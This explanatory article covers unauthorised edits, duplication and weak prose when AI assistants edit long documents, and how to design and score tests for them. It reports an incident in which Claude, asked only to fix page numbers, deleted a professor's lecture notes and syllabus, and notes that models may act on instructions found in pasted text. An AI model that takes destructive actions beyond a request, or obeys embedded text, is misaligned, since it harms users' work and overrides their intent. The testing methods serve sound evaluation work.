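# Unauthorised edits, duplicated output and weak prose in long documents edited by AI assistants, and how to test for them

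## What the three failures are and what counts as permission

When an AI assistant edits a document, it takes the document and an instruction, the *edit request*, and returns a changed version. People use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to edit reports, contracts, manuscripts and stories, some of them hundreds of pages long. Even an assistant that understands the request can change text that nobody asked it to change, repeat passages, or return worse prose than it received, and the user may not notice.

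A case from November 2026 shows the first of these failures on a large scale. William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's assistant Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, and went to lunch. In a post on X, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus". Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) gives the fullest account of what he found when he returned. Before Baude noticed anything was missing, Claude had left a message admitting that it had deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox.

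Claude found one wrong reference, involving pages 484 and 485, but did not make the corrections, according to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026). It later blamed its "own carelessness", a phrase quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (2026), but this apology does not identify which step removed the files. Sina does not name the version of Claude, and it is not possible to tell from this one incident how often this happens or which models are prone to it.

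It does show the difference between access and permission. A language model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, gives it files, tools and instructions, and some harness must have let Claude delete things on Baude's machine. Sina reports that Baude advised keeping good backups before giving an AI agent access to files. But his request covered only page numbers in one set of notes, no matter how many folders Claude could open.

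### The three failures

An **unauthorised edit** is a change that the user didn't ask for and that the requested edits don't require, whether or not it improves the text. For example, if a user asks an assistant to correct the spelling in a lease, changing "the tenant may renew" to "the tenant will renew" is an unauthorised edit.

An unauthorised edit that the assistant does not report to the user is a *silent change*. The deletion of Baude's files was unauthorised but not silent, because Claude reported it. Reporting a change lets the user undo it but does not authorise it. A milder and more familiar kind of unauthorised edit is *over-editing*, in which the assistant makes the requested edit but changes more than it needed to. For example, a user asks it to shorten one sentence and it rewrites the whole paragraph.

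**Duplicated output** is text that the assistant repeats without purpose, either verbatim or reworded. For example, a user asks for a paragraph on costs in chapter 2 of a report, and the assistant restates the paragraph on costs already in chapter 5.

Repetition counts as a failure only when it is "without purpose". A story may have a refrain, a manual may print the same warning before every dangerous step, and a contract has to repeat its defined terms exactly. Counting repeated phrases is therefore not enough, and someone also has to decide whether the repetition serves a purpose.

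**Weak prose** is writing that is vaguer, wordier, flatter or more formulaic than the user's text, or than the task calls for. For example, a user asks for a livelier version of "The bridge closed in March after an inspector found rust in two cables", and gets "In March, significant structural concerns ultimately led to the closure of this vital bridge".

The new sentence is grammatical and sounds more important, but it leaves out the inspector, the rust and the two cables. This failure is the hardest to define, since good readers disagree about prose. Comparing the revision with the original makes testing easier, because a tester can at least point to what the revision lost.

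One change can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, an assistant that pastes a second copy of a paragraph into a chapter the user never mentioned has both made an unauthorised edit and duplicated output. The categories are still worth separating because testers detect each one differently. They find unauthorised edits by comparing the old version with the new one, duplicates by searching the new version for repeated text, and weak prose by judging its quality.

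### Why length matters

A user can reread all of a one-page letter, but rereading a 50,000-word manuscript at 250 words a minute takes more than three hours, which is too long to spend checking every small correction. The user is likely to check only the passage they asked about and miss unauthorised edits elsewhere. A user who instead rereads 50 of 500 paragraphs, picked at random, has a one in ten chance of coming across a single altered paragraph.

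Length can also increase the number of errors, depending on how the assistant edits. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. It can edit by *regeneration*, writing the whole document out again token by token, including the parts meant to stay the same. It can also make a *targeted edit*, which replaces only a named passage.

Suppose a model regenerating a document reproduces each paragraph correctly 999 times in 1,000, and errors in different paragraphs are independent. A 20-paragraph letter then comes through intact with probability 0.999^20, or about 98%. For a 500-paragraph manuscript, the probability is 0.999^500, or about 61%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real errors may well cluster, but a model that looks almost perfect on short texts could still damage a long one fairly often.

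A *diff*, a computed list of the insertions, deletions and replacements between two versions of a text, greatly reduces how much the user has to reread. It may be all the user needs for a small request. But the user must still work out whether the request permitted each change, and after a broad revision the list can be nearly as long as the document.

Diffs are also less useful for catching the other two failures. If the assistant adds a paragraph on page 90 that repeats one on page 10, the diff shows an ordinary insertion, which may look fine to anyone who has forgotten page 10. Weak prose can be hard to spot for a similar reason. A reader of the diff would probably accept one formulaic closing sentence, which does little harm, but forty of them, one at the end of every subsection, make a report tiresome to read.

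### What a request permits

An edit request divides a document into text identified in the request, text that must change as a result, and text the request doesn't affect. For example, a user editing a supply contract writes, "Change the delivery period in clause 4 from 30 days to 45."

The *target text* is the text the request names or plainly points to, here the figure in clause 4. A *required update* is text the request does not name but which must change for the document to stay consistent. For example, if a schedule at the back of the contract repeats the delivery period, leaving the schedule at 30 days would make the contract inconsistent. Everything else is *protected text*, which the edit should not change.

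Protected text can look very much like text that needs an update. If clause 9 gives the buyer 30 days to pay, that figure must stay because it has nothing to do with delivery. A preamble recording that an earlier agreement between the parties allowed 30 days for delivery must also stay, since the new contract does not alter what the old one provided. An assistant that replaces every "30 days" in the file makes two unauthorised edits, while one that changes only clause 4 misses a required update. A test that only counted changes would score the second assistant higher, even though it left the contract inconsistent.

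Some consequences are uncertain. Suppose the contract also charges the supplier a late fee from day 31. The user probably wants the fee to start on day 46, but the parties may have agreed on something else. The assistant should leave the fee clause alone and point out the problem in its reply. The user can answer a question in a few seconds, but a wrong guess about money may stay in the contract until somebody relies on it.

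How much a request permits also depends on its verb. Suppose two users give an assistant these sentences from the same contract: "The Buyer may recieve a discount of up to 5% if delivery is late. Delivery is late when it happens later than 30 days after the order." One user asks the assistant to "fix the typos" and the other asks it to "improve this section".

| Possible change | "Fix the typos" | "Improve this section" |
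|---|---|---|
| "recieve" becomes "receive" | Permitted | Permitted |
| "when it happens later than 30 days" becomes "if it takes place more than 30 days" | Not permitted | Permitted |
| "may receive" becomes "will receive" | Not permitted | Not permitted: it changes what the buyer can claim |
| New wording in the next section | Not permitted | Not permitted: the request names this section only |

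"Fix the typos" covers a class of errors that each have a fairly definite correction. "Improve this section" gives the assistant considerable discretion over wording and order, but not permission to change the substance, such as the terms of a deal, or anything outside the section. What counts as substance depends on the kind of document. A novelist who asks for a better scene may welcome a new image but object to a new character.

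Even when the request is as narrow as "fix the typos", people may disagree about whether a missing comma is a typo, or whether the request covers mixed British and American spelling. A tester has to settle such cases before seeing any output, which is one reason to use labelled test items.

### When a better sentence is still unauthorised

An unauthorised edit can be a defect even when it makes the text read better, because the assistant often cannot see why the wording is as it is. A clumsy clause may be the result of a week's negotiation, copy the language of a statute, or match a second document outside the conversation. Somebody senior may already have approved it. Smoothing a sentence in a witness statement is a defect however well the result reads, because the sentence is no longer what the witness said. The same applies to a silent change in a set of business instructions.

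Even a harmless unauthorised change makes work for the user, who has to find it, read it and decide whether to keep it. The user asked for a narrow edit partly to avoid that work.

The objection has some force, because most people who ask for a spelling check would want to know that a total in a table is wrong. An assistant can mention the error in its reply and leave the table unchanged, so that the user can decide whether to correct it.

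Tests therefore need to score permission and quality separately. Testers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. If they ask the judge only which of two versions is better, it may prefer the one with the polished witness statement, and the test will then reward the unauthorised edit it was meant to catch. A test that scores only permission may pass a revision that stays strictly within the request but is badly written.

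### What OpenAI says about scope

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes, including "controlling side effects", "staying within bounds", expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent, using tools with some independence, to fill in details missing from its instructions "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

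Baude's request was of this kind. "Update the page numbers" does not specify which files to open or how to do the work, so Claude had to fill in those details. Claude is not an OpenAI model, but by OpenAI's standard, deleting a current syllabus would plainly be an uncontrolled side effect. It seems reasonable to treat an altered sentence in a protected chapter as a smaller one. OpenAI's documents describe how the company intends its models to behave, and only tests can show how far the models comply.

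The Model Spec's "Chain of Command" also bears on whose permission counts, because it sets out how to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. A developer who builds an editing product can give the model standing instructions that the user never sees, for instance to apply a firm's house style to every document. A user who asks for typo corrections may then get changed headings as well. To the user this looks like an unauthorised edit, although the assistant was following an instruction. Before calling such a change a failure of the model, a tester needs to read everything the model received, including any standing instructions, and decide which instructions should have prevailed.

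## How an assistant edits a file and where unrequested changes enter

An assistant asked to change the delivery period in clause 4 of the supply contract from 30 days to 45 can make the edit in several ways. It can write out the whole contract with the new figure, quote a passage and supply its replacement, return only the sentences it rewrote, or run a program on the file. Any of these methods can produce a correct contract, but they tend to introduce errors in different places, so knowing which one the assistant used helps a tester decide where to look.

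### Writing the whole document out again

When a model regenerates the contract, nothing marks clause 9 as text to keep unchanged. The model reproduces the clause by the same kind of prediction it uses to write new text, so it can replace the original wording with a more common one. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) describes preservation under this method as "implicit in generation".

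*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) analysed 154 edits to short documents such as meeting notes and a scientific abstract. About 98% of the tokens in the correct edited versions belonged to lines that the model could have copied straight from the original. When a model regenerates such a document, nearly all of its output should therefore be unchanged text.

An editing error may change a word or drop a paragraph. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested delegated editing and found that deleted content accounted for 70–73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Checking whether the document got shorter would therefore miss most of the Claude models' damage.

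*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested regeneration on configuration files, where a program can check every field. Each of the 83 requests asked for one value to be changed, and each model attempted every request five times. Gemini 3.7 Flash altered something unrelated in 97.6% of its rewrites. Claude Sonnet 5 got 405 of 415 right, and its ten failures were all on six requests that it handled correctly in other runs, so a tester who ran each request once could easily have missed some of them. About 80 of the 83 requests concerned the same file, so these rates may not hold for other configuration files, let alone for prose.

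There is some evidence from prose, but only for very small models. *Reviser* (2026) compares models that rewrite a draft with models that write only the changed tokens. When asked to make wording neutral, the rewriters scored 49 and 57 on SARI, a measure of whether an edit keeps, adds and deletes the right words. The models that wrote only changes scored 67 and 69, about what an unedited draft scores. In other tasks, the models that wrote only changes left most passages they were supposed to paraphrase nearly unchanged, and they were worse than the rewriters at correcting grammar.

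Users may not know whether an assistant will edit part of a document or rewrite all of it. When OpenAI launched canvas, an editing window in ChatGPT, it trained GPT-4o to make targeted edits if the user had selected text and otherwise to favour rewrites, according to OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024). The same request could therefore expose either one paragraph or the whole document to unrequested changes, depending on whether the user had selected text. OpenAI was still adjusting this behaviour at the time, and its later models may choose differently.

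### Replacing a quoted passage

In find-and-replace editing, the model quotes a passage and supplies new text, and the harness replaces the passage in the file. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes such a command, for which the quotation must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. If it matches nothing, the developer should return an error so that the model can try again.

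A failed match does no damage by itself. The model may then quote the passage correctly, or it may write out the whole file, which brings back the risks of regeneration.

A quotation that matches more than once is more dangerous. In the supply contract, "30 days" appears in the preamble, clause 4 and clause 9, so a harness that changes the first match would alter the preamble and leave clause 4 as it was. Anthropic's sample code for developers replaces text only if it finds exactly one match, but developers have to build in that check themselves.

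Liu tested this by converting 31 correct prose edits into find-and-replace instructions and running them through a program that changed the first match. Six came out wrong, all because the quoted passage occurred more than once. No model took part, so the errors came entirely from the format and the program that applied it.

Some harnesses ask the model for a diff instead, with line numbers and a few unchanged lines to show where each change goes. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) cites benchmark results in which such formats produced more edits that the harness could not apply, especially with weaker models. The obvious remedy is a more tolerant program, but this can make things worse. Davineni collected 415 diffs from Claude Sonnet 5 and applied them in several ways:

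| How the program applied the diffs | Result |
|---|---|
| Strictly, rejecting any mismatch | 2.7% applied correctly, nearly all the rest rejected |
| By finding the surrounding text, ignoring line numbers | 67.5% applied correctly, none misapplied |
| With GNU patch, a standard tool, set to tolerate mismatches | 96.4% applied, but 14% of those were wrong |

GNU patch gave no error when it put a change in the wrong place. For a contract, a rejected edit is much better than a misplaced one, because the user can see that nothing happened.

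### Returning only the rewritten sentences

An assistant can also return only the sentences it changed, each with the number of the sentence the harness should replace. *EditPropBench* (2026), a test of edits to scientific manuscripts, calls this a "patch edit" and compares it with returning the full manuscript. Chat assistants do something similar when they reply with a new sentence for the user to paste in.

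If the user or the harness inserts the new sentence without removing the old one, clause 4 gives two delivery periods, 30 days and then 45. If the number marking the sentence's position is wrong, the new sentence overwrites a neighbouring one. Liu simulated such errors for a related method, in which the model copies unchanged text by citing line numbers. Randomly shifting those numbers by at most one line cut the share of documents that came out exactly right from 100% to 15%. Most of these documents were code, but losing or repeating a line would matter in a contract too.

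Even a correct sentence in the right place may not fit with what follows. If the old sentence ended with "the Supplier" and the new one ends with "the Buyer", a following sentence that begins "It must also" seems to bind the wrong party.

### Running a program on the file

An assistant with a programming tool can write a short script and run it on the document. A script doesn't make copying errors, and it suits mechanical jobs such as changing a company's name in 400 places. But it applies its rule wherever the text matches, even where the change is wrong. A script that replaces "Reed" with "Hart" also turns the town of Reedham into Hartham, and may change the name inside a quotation that should stay exact.

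Saving the file can introduce further changes. Davineni warns that loading a configuration file into a program and writing it out again can reorder its entries and strip its comments. A script that opens and saves a formatted report could similarly lose footnotes or tracked changes, even if it preserves the wording.

A script can also affect other files. It is unclear which step removed William Baude's lecture notes in November, but comparing only the notes he wanted updated with their earlier version would not have shown that his current syllabus was missing.

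### What a targeted edit protects and what it misses

Replacing a quoted passage and returning numbered sentences are both targeted edits. Software copies everything outside the named passage, so the model cannot reword it. At the illustrative error rate of one paragraph in 1,000, replacing a single paragraph has a 0.1% chance of introducing a copying error, compared with 39% for regenerating a 500-paragraph manuscript.

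This protection depends on how much the model quotes. A model that replaces all of clause 4 to change one number also regenerates the rest of the clause. A tester can check for this in the log by comparing the length of the quoted passage with the number of words that had to change.

A targeted edit can instead miss other passages that need the same change. The schedule at the back of the contract repeats the delivery period, and a model that has read only clause 4 will not update it there. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that looks for such passages before the model edits anything.

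LEDGER first splits a document into units such as sections, paragraphs and tables, and records how they are linked. One unit may contain another, cite it by name ("Theorem 2"), depend on it without naming it ("this bound"), or cover a similar topic. A language model finds the citations and the unnamed dependencies. To find the dependencies, it judges whether one unit would still make sense without the other.

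When an edit request arrives, LEDGER finds the target and collects the units linked to it in either direction. It ranks explicit citations first, then implicit dependencies, then topical similarity. The model receives as many of these units as fit within a fixed limit, usually 10–15% of the document. After the edit, LEDGER checks that cross-references still point to something that exists and that terms are still consistent, then updates its record of links.

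Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,900 cases, ranging from rewording a paragraph to moving a section. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.2, all of which have newer successors. The models averaged 57% on consistency when given the whole document and 76% with LEDGER. Consistency here measures whether references, terms and linked passages still agree after the edit. Giving a model the whole document was evidently not enough to ensure that it updated everything a change affected.

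Much of the system's consistency depended on the links. When the researchers left them out and relied on similarity of topic, consistency fell to 62%. Moving and renumbering sections remained difficult even for the full system, which scored 54%.

These results do not show whether targeted editing is safer than regeneration, because every method in the comparison rewrote only the target section. The documents were synthetic, with references inserted from templates, and real cross-references are often harder to find. Of the 1,900 cases, 780 tested how the system handled longer documents. The overall pass rates, 41% without LEDGER and 78% with it, are hard to interpret because LEDGER's pass rate is higher than its consistency rate, even though a case was meant to pass only if it was consistent.

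One worked example in *LEDGER* also suggests how a search for linked passages can go too far. The request is to strengthen Theorem 2 in a paper on hotel pricing, so that a gap that grew slowly with the number of periods becomes constant. Wang and colleagues note that editing the theorem alone would leave six dependent passages out of date, and LEDGER updates them all. But in the proof outline, LEDGER supplies a new argument for the stronger claim, and it changes the description of a case study that confirmed the old theorem so that the study appears to confirm the new one.

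The paper is now consistent, but the new argument may be wrong and the case study may not support the stronger result. Like the preamble to the supply contract, the case study records something that a change elsewhere cannot alter. The assistant would have done better to leave that passage alone and tell the user about the conflict.

### Comments absorbed into the document

Some unrequested changes start in the user's message, whatever editing method the assistant uses. Suppose a user asks for a clearer version of a paragraph, pastes it in, and types underneath, "I barely slept last night." The user knows where the pasted text ends, but the model usually receives the message as one block of text, so it may include the remark in the revised paragraph.

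Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (October 2026) called this error *absorption* in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* and tested 20 models for it. They took 300 pieces of code and prose from six public sources and wrote six versions of the request for each. The first, the control, had no comment. The next three each added a casual comment in a different place: on the line after the pasted text, after a blank line, or outside markers around the text. The fifth kept the markers and told the model to leave out anything outside them. The sixth had no markers and replaced the casual comment with one that suited the material, such as a code comment after code.

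A scoring program counted a comment as absorbed only if its meaning appeared in the edited text but not in the control. The table gives the percentage of comments absorbed by three leading models and by the models with the lowest and highest rates on the next-line version.

| Model | Next line | After blank line | Outside markers | Markers and instruction | Comment suits the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
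| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 |

A blank line did not significantly help any of the 20 models. Markers helped all of them except Llama-3.1-8B.

The models sometimes reworded the user's comment, so a search for the exact words would miss it. In a technical question, DeepSeek V4 Pro turned the remark about sleep into "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified". Claude Opus 4.8 ended a scientific passage with "considerably more comfortable", which came from a comment about office chairs.

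Four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, absorbed 86–98% of casual comments after short pieces of prose but no more than 2% after code. When the comment was itself a line of code commentary, Claude Opus 4.8's rate on code rose from zero to 81%. It is not clear that the models are at fault in every case. "Has anyone benchmarked this pattern against the Redis-backed approach?" looks like the natural last line of a technical post, and a human editor who saw only the plain text might keep it too.

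The added instruction eliminated detected absorption in ten models, but 16 of 50 Python programs that Claude Opus 4.8 edited with it contained syntax errors, compared with none when the researchers used markers alone. Eight of the 16 had errors because the model had copied the marker lines into the program. A tester who tries a fix for one kind of unrequested change therefore has to check the rest of the edit again.

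Panthi and colleagues constructed these messages from only 24 casual comments, and their scoring program may miss some paraphrases. Their rates do not measure how often absorption happens in ordinary use. Some software now tries to prevent it. In the VS Code editor, the chat box of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, marks any paste of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. By the researchers' count, that rule would leave 100 of their 300 examples unmarked.

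Pasted text can also cause unrequested changes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* warns developers that the model may follow instructions in text the user pasted. For example, if a draft includes a colleague's old note saying "cut this section", a user who asked only for a spelling check could lose the section.

### Edit history left in the text

An assistant can also write the history of an edit into the document. *Accretive Editing* (Fuller, 2026) describes a software documentation page which stated that a project could authenticate with Amazon Bedrock. Fuller replaced Bedrock with another service, LiteLLM, and Claude updated the sentence to "This project can authenticate with LiteLLM but no longer supports Amazon Bedrock."

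The new sentence is true, but a first-time reader has no reason to care about Bedrock. Fuller calls this *accretive editing*, because the assistant adds a correction to the old information instead of replacing it. He agrees that users should hear about such a change, but thinks it belongs in a changelog or an announcement.

In Fuller's experience, telling the model to write less only shortens the leftover mention of the old service, to "LiteLLM, not Amazon Bedrock", and asking it to avoid flourishes at the end of sentences moves the mention into a new sentence. Telling it to "replace obsolete text with accurate text" and to make the document read as though it had always been correct worked better, but didn't eliminate the problem. Fuller suggests that the model mentions both services because both names are in its input, but says this is speculation.

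All this comes from a user report that gives neither a rate nor the version of Claude, but the problem is still easy to test for. After an edit that replaces one fact with another, a tester can search the changed passage for the old fact and for phrases such as "no longer", "previously" and "instead of". Someone then has to judge whether the reader needs the comparison. An amendment to a contract may have to state the old delivery period, but a new version of the contract that reads "45 days (previously 30 days)" could cause a dispute over which period applies.

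### What a tester should record

A wrong word in clause 9 of a contract could come from a copying error, a replacement in the wrong place or a badly written script. The finished contract looks the same in each case, so a tester needs a record of how the assistant edited it.

The record should give the editing method and list every tool call in order, including failed ones, because a model may have tried find-and-replace twice and then regenerated the file. It should also include what the harness does when the quoted text appears in more than one place, and how much of the document the model read. Anthropic lets developers limit how many characters its viewing command returns, and a model that received only the first 10,000 would not have seen a schedule at the end.

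Settings can change a result completely. In an early run, Davineni capped output at 4,000 tokens for a file of about 9,300, and Claude Sonnet 5 appeared to get 2.4% of its rewrites right. With a higher cap, it got 97.6% right. On Claude Opus 5.5, the model's hidden reasoning counts towards the same limit as its reply, so a cap larger than the document can still cut it short. Anthropic also cautions that the same effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks, does not produce the same amount of thinking on different models. A tester should record the effort level, output limit and any other available settings for every run.

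The model's exact name also matters. Panthi and colleagues ran some of their conditions more than a month apart, and for six models they could not confirm that the service supplied the same version both times. A dated version name, where the company offers one, reduces this doubt.

The tester should keep the full message, any earlier conversation, and untouched copies of the file from before and after the edit. The tester should also note which parts of the message and conversation the user pasted. Both copies of the file should stay in their original format, because converting them to plain text could hide a lost footnote. If the assistant could access other files, the tester should save the whole folder.

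## Writing test items: what must change and what must stay

A test item consists of a document, an edit request and labels that mark each sentence as target text, a required update or protected text. The tester writes the labels before running any assistant, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the output.

For example, a housing association with 4,000 tenants has drafted a 400-sentence report on a tenant survey. The draft gives the number of tenants interviewed this year as 2,200, but the true number is 800. The edit request is "Change the number of tenants interviewed this year from 2,200 to 800 wherever the report gives it."

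The five sentences that give the number are the target text. Another 15 depend on it and are required updates. One gives the response rate as 55%, which should now be 20%, and another says that "more than half of our tenants took part". The remaining 380 sentences are protected.

Some of the protected sentences should look as if they need changing, as the 30-day payment term did in the supply contract. Here, a sentence saying that the association also interviewed 2,200 tenants in 2021 must stay as it is. Without that sentence, an assistant that replaces every "2,200" in the file might pass the test.

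Required updates are harder to find, because a search for "2,200" won't find a phrase that depends on that number, such as "more than half". The tester has to list the facts that the request changes, then read the whole document and check whether each sentence would still be true. Wang and colleagues mention some easily overlooked updates. Renaming a company may mean changing its abbreviations too, and revising a figure's caption can make a distant paragraph about "the linear scaling shown in the figure" wrong.

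When a sentence must change, parts of it may still have to stay, so the tester should note those parts as well as labelling the whole sentence. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three AI products on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. One task called for a new deadline of 30 days after acceptance. One product, WorkBuddy, wrote in the new deadline but left out an existing condition that the invoice had to be compliant. The tester also has to count sentences that the assistant adds separately, because they have no label.

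### Why required updates need their own label

If the tester used only two labels, target and protected, the 15 dependent sentences in the housing report would count as protected. An assistant that correctly changed all 20 sentences would appear to have damaged 15 of 395 protected ones, or 3.8%. An assistant that changed only the five target sentences would get a perfect score, even though it would leave the report with contradictory claims that 800 of 4,000 tenants took part and that more than half did.

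Labelling the 15 sentences as text the assistant *may* change would stop the test from penalising the careful assistant, but the lazy one would still pass. As Wu and Wu point out, authorising an edit does not make it mandatory, so the labels must show which changes are mandatory. In another of their tasks, WorkBuddy correctly revised a rule so that a 15-minute delay counted as late, but the document's summary still listed a flight with a 15-minute delay as on time. A test that checked only the rule would have missed the error.

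### How EditPropBench generates its labels

Labelling 400 sentences by hand is slow, and dependencies are easy to miss. *EditPropBench*, which Garvin Kruthof of the Technical University of Munich released in May 2026, avoids both problems because the dependencies were chosen before the document was written.

Each document starts as a *fact graph*, which records the document's facts, which of them follow from others, and which sentences depend on each one. A program turns the graph into a synthetic manuscript about machine-learning research. GPT-5 mini then rewrites each sentence in more natural prose, and a check confirms that the required facts are still there. Finally, the program pairs the manuscript with a request to change one fact. The labels follow from the graph. The main set has 122 items based on 89 manuscripts, with an average of 15.6 required updates per item.

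In one item, the request changes a dataset's size from 215 documents to 80. The fact graph links the number to the description "medium-scale", which must become "small-scale". Other sentences express the same idea less directly. *EditPropBench* sorts the required updates into four types.

| Type of dependent sentence | Example of wording | Number in the main set |
|---|---|---|
| Number mention: repeats the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 |
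| Literal qualifier: uses the standard label for the size | "medium-scale" | 226 |
| Implicit: uses one of a small set of paraphrases | "of intermediate scope" | 168 |
| Free-form: describes the size in any other way | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 274 |

A find-and-replace program can correct the number mentions and, with a list of labels, the literal qualifiers. To correct "neither tiny nor sprawling", an editor has to recognise that the phrase describes the dataset's size and no longer fits 80 documents.

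*EditPropBench* has three editing protocols. In a *patch edit*, the model returns only the rewritten sentences. In a *direct edit*, it returns the full revised manuscript. In *plan-then-edit*, it writes a short plan and then the full manuscript.

### The three scores and the results

*EditPropBench* scores each group of sentences separately:

- *Local edit success* is the number of target sentences correctly updated, divided by the number of target sentences.
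- *Edit-ripple adherence* is the number of required updates correctly made, divided by the number of required updates.
- *Collateral damage rate* is the number of protected sentences damaged, divided by the number of protected sentences.

A perfect edit scores 1, 1 and 0.

The main results cover 461 hard cases, which are the implicit and free-form sentences plus 19 sentences that the edit should remove. Five models making direct edits scored between 0.148 and 0.705 on edit-ripple adherence. The best was Claude Opus 4.7, which newer Claude models have since replaced. When it failed, it usually left the dependent sentence unchanged. The scorer gave no credit for 17 sentences it correctly deleted, and counting those would raise its score to about 0.74.

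*EditPropBench* found that asking Claude Opus 4.7 to plan before editing lowered its score from 0.705 to 0.555. After planning, it got wrong 74 of the 192 free-form sentences and 32 of the 122 implicit sentences that it had corrected in direct edits. It lost almost nothing on sentences that repeated the number. GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern. The models may have left some dependent sentences out of their plans and then kept to those plans, but the paper does not establish the cause. A tester could check this by saving the plans and comparing them with the labels.

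The mix of sentence types in a test can hide these failures. In a second set of items, which scored all four types together, a find-and-replace program scored 0.75, Claude Haiku 4.5 making patch edits scored 0.77, and GPT-5 mini making direct edits scored 0.90. Find-and-replace could handle most of the required updates in that set. A tester should therefore report edit-ripple adherence for each type of sentence, or at least separate the updates that find-and-replace could make from the rest.

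These results don't cover over-editing. *EditPropBench* defines a collateral damage rate but doesn't report it for any of the models. The only figure it gives, a mean of 0.007, is for a program that returned every manuscript unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7 made 70% of the hard updates, but we can't tell whether it also changed text it should have left alone.

A reported damage rate of zero would not rule out unauthorised edits, because the LLM judge that grades protected sentences does not count harmless rewording as damage. This is reasonable if the tester only wants to know whether the facts survived, but a user who asked for one number to change did not ask for rewording. A tester should also count every protected sentence that changed at all.

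### Scoring two assistants on the housing report

Suppose two assistants edit the housing report. The first replaces "2,200" in the five target sentences and corrects three sentences that give the response rate as 55%. It misses the 12 required updates in sentences that contain neither figure, such as "more than half of our tenants took part". The second writes out the whole report again. It corrects all five target sentences and makes 14 of the required updates, but damages 38 protected sentences, including the one about the 2021 survey.

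| Score | Changes too little | Changes too much |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit success | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Edit-ripple adherence | 3/15 = 0.20 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Collateral damage rate | 0/380 = 0.00 | 38/380 = 0.10 |

Local edit success does not distinguish between them, so both would pass a test that measured nothing else. In a report where only 20 sentences needed to change, a collateral damage rate of 0.10 means 38 damaged sentences.

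Combining the scores into one figure makes things worse. The first assistant handled 388 of the 400 sentences correctly, or 97%, and the second handled 361, or 90%. An assistant that returned the report untouched would score higher than the second, at 95%, because 380 of the sentences were supposed to stay the same.

Wu and Wu found a similar problem with scoring by points. They took 50 simple tasks, made the correct edit in each and added one unrelated change. The files still averaged 90 points out of 100. All 50 failed under a rule that a file passes only if it meets every requirement.

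The strict rule, however, doesn't show how much of a task was done correctly. None of the three products passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, although their average scores ranged from 44 to 51 out of 100. The checker applied dozens of checks to each delivered set of files, and failing one check counted the same as failing most of them. It is better to report the three scores separately, along with the number of items on which the assistant got everything right.

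### Synthetic and real documents

The main advantage of a synthetic document is that the tester can know everything that should change. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 642 test cases for editing Microsoft Word files. Each file contains only the structure needed for the operation being tested, and the checks cover the requested change and relevant things that should stay the same, such as the surrounding text or the number of paragraphs. Most of these operations concern formatting and layout, but the approach works for prose too. If an assistant fails on a short, controlled document, the tester can fairly easily see why.

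A controlled document may also be too simple. Its author can only include the dependencies they thought of, whereas a real report may have had several editors and already contradict itself. To find out whether the dependencies in *EditPropBench* occur in practice, Kruthof used GPT-5 mini to search 199 recent papers on language-processing benchmarks and datasets. The search found that 74 of them (37%) contained qualitative claims that depended on a number. This suggests that such dependencies are common in these papers, although a model made the classifications. It does not show that assistants would score the same on real papers as on synthetic ones.

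Automatically generated labels can still be disputed. Two people, one of them Kruthof, reviewed a sample of the edited sentences. On the hard ones, they agreed closely on whether a sentence had been made consistent with the new fact (kappa 0.93), but no better than chance on whether it *should* have changed (kappa −0.06). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It can be low when nearly every sentence gets the same answer, so the low score does not prove that the labels are wrong, but it is a good reason to have a second person label at least some of the items independently.

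Real documents provide realistic text, but somebody has to label what must change and what must stay. Revision histories are an unreliable source of these labels because they record what authors changed, which may not be what needed changing. *Re3* (2024) labels every edit in 314 scientific papers by what the edit did and what it was for, but an author may have polished a sentence that was already fine and overlooked another that had become false.

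Editing histories are more useful for deciding how large the requested edits should be. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 keystroke logs of people revising abstracts. About 62% of the editing bursts affected a phrase and 29% a sentence or more. A test consisting only of requests to rewrite whole sections would not resemble this work.

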